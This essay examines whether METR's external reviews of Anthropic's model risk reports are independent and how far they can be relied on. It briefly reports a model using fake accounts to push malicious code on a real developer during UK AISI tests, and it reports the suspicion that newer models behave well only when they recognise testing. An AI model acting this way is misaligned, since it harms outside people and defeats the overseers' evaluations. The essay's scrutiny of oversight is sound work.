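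The letter to Congress on Calvin's list concerned these incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic called them a consequence of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from the statement. The testers did make a setup error, and it is a reasonable part of the explanation, but it does not rule out a fault in the model. Anthropic had told lawmakers that the error was the cause, and the model's goals were not, before it published its full assessment in September. The letter is better evidence of how the company speaks to lawmakers than of its researchers' judgement, since the researchers may have had no part in the wording.

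Anthropic's first count of the incidents was also too low, and preparing for METR's outside review helped it find the error. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, before METR had read any of them. The set included the January incident involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

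The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. This time the institute had allowed internet access on purpose. In one run, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code.

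Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses in October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic credited the improvement to better training, while the institute thought the newer models might have behaved well because they realised they were being tested.

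Anthropic's explanation is convenient for the company because it implies that Anthropic has fixed much of the problem. The institute's explanation implies that the problem may still exist and has become harder to see. The results fit both explanations. The institute is not perfectly neutral either, since the incident happened in its own test and under its own rules on internet access, which gave it some reason to emphasize the model's role. Both parties agreed about what the models did and disagreed only about what it meant, and most of METR's disagreements with Anthropic were also about interpretation.

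### Four companies in the same month

All five reviews in the table involve the same company and the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed all four between 16 February and 16 March for the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or control.

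This comparison is fairer than one between OpenAI's system cards and Anthropic's risk reports, because the evaluator, the dates and the question were the same for each company. Redactions were also less of a problem than in November. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions from the published report.

But METR made its own assessment instead of checking ratings the companies had already published. Measuring bias would require each of the four companies to record its own estimate first. If all four estimates were then lower than METR's, the cause would more likely be something the companies share, such as a commercial interest in reassuring people, than one company's culture. The gap could also arise because METR tends to overestimate, which a second evaluator could test.

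These four companies agreed to take part, and a company that expected to look bad could decline. Anthropic has also exposed its arguments to more published criticism than cautious legal advice might recommend. Any bias found among the volunteers may therefore be smaller than the bias in the rest of the industry.

### Whether METR is independent

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would fail the legal independence test for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest, and so might one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw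 from reviewing Anthropic under such a rule.

Gyges also objects to how METR is funded. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it accepts tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, that could be worth millions of dollars. It also received a $10 million grant through a RAND Corporation programme that had been funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Bowman and colleagues list Karnofsky as one of the four people who wrote the sabotage report that METR reviewed in October 2025.

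These facts show a conflict of interest much more clearly than they show bias. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND understood from the start that the grant would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. METR says on its website that other AI companies also give it tokens, so the gift is no reason to favour Anthropic over its rivals, though it may be a reason to stay on good terms with the industry. In the E-Settle experiments, working for one side biased the agents much more clearly than getting to know the client did, and METR's staff do not work for Anthropic. Years of friendship could still matter more than the few minutes those agents had to get to know the client.

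METR may also be biased in the other direction. People who take a non-profit salary to study catastrophic risk probably worry about it more than most, and donors would have less reason to fund METR if AI turned out to be harmless.

Gyges is more convincing about power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has more than 5,000 and can end METR's access whenever it likes. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. Anthropic's staff together work that many hours in 12 or 13 minutes of the working day. Clients' staff also far outnumber their auditors, but the clients cannot legally go without an audit.

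Anthropic has also had varying degrees of control over what METR publishes.

| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's control over the text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| September, summary of tests on Mythos 5.1 | Could review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final version |
| October, review of the August risk report | Could veto publication or remove any part | Removed nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
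| November, assessment of research speed | Could remove non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

An outside evaluator can depend heavily on the company whose model it assesses. In its September work, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's staff had sincerely misread their own results, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

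The November redactions created a different problem, because readers can't check how METR reached its main conclusions about risk, though METR was free to publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

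METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the suspicion that it is too friendly with Anthropic to speak up. It called one report's evidence inadequate and another's far from adequate, and it told readers whenever Anthropic had the right to edit or veto. Gyges wrote in September, before the two harshest reviews of the August report appeared. Still, a friendly reviewer might also criticise the arguments freely but never dispute the rating. METR's independence will not be fully tested until it believes that Anthropic's rating is wrong.

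The reviews also came too late to affect the decisions they examined. METR published its verdicts on the July models 97 and 113 days after the date they covered, and by then Anthropic had issued a system card for Mythos 5.1. Auditors also report on last year's accounts after the fact, but the delay matters more for AI models because they are used to build their successors.

### How much five agreements can prove

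METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in all five reviews, but this is strong evidence only against a high error rate. Suppose Anthropic rated its models one step too low in 30 percent of risk assessments, and METR always noticed. The chance of five agreements in a row would still be 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. It would fall below 5 percent only if the error rate were above about 45 percent. These calculations also overstate the evidence because they treat the reviews as independent. METR did all five, two concern Opus 4.6 and two concern the July models.

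The reviews are more informative about confidence. In every review, METR thought at least some of Anthropic's arguments were weaker than the company had presented them. The three known errors (the miscounted survey answer, the missed incident and the gap in the filters) all made the models look safer. If errors were equally likely to make a model look safer or less safe, all three would favour the company one time in eight. That is suggestive, but people also look harder for errors that hide danger, and hardly anyone would report that a company had mistakenly made its model look less safe.

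There is moderate evidence that Anthropic has been too sure of its reassuring conclusions, but little evidence that those conclusions were wrong. We would expect roughly this from the study of practising auditors, in which working for the company changed their answers in a minority of difficult cases. We would also expect it if current models were not very dangerous, because careful and careless judges would then reach the same rating. The two explanations will become easier to tell apart as models become more capable and "low" stops being the obvious rating.

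Numerical estimates would speed up the comparison of company ratings with outside reviews. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since October Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish. Those six and Anthropic's evaluators could each write down a probability of catastrophe for every new model before seeing the other group's estimate. Twenty such pairs would reveal a twofold difference between the groups, which would be hidden if both just called the risk "low".
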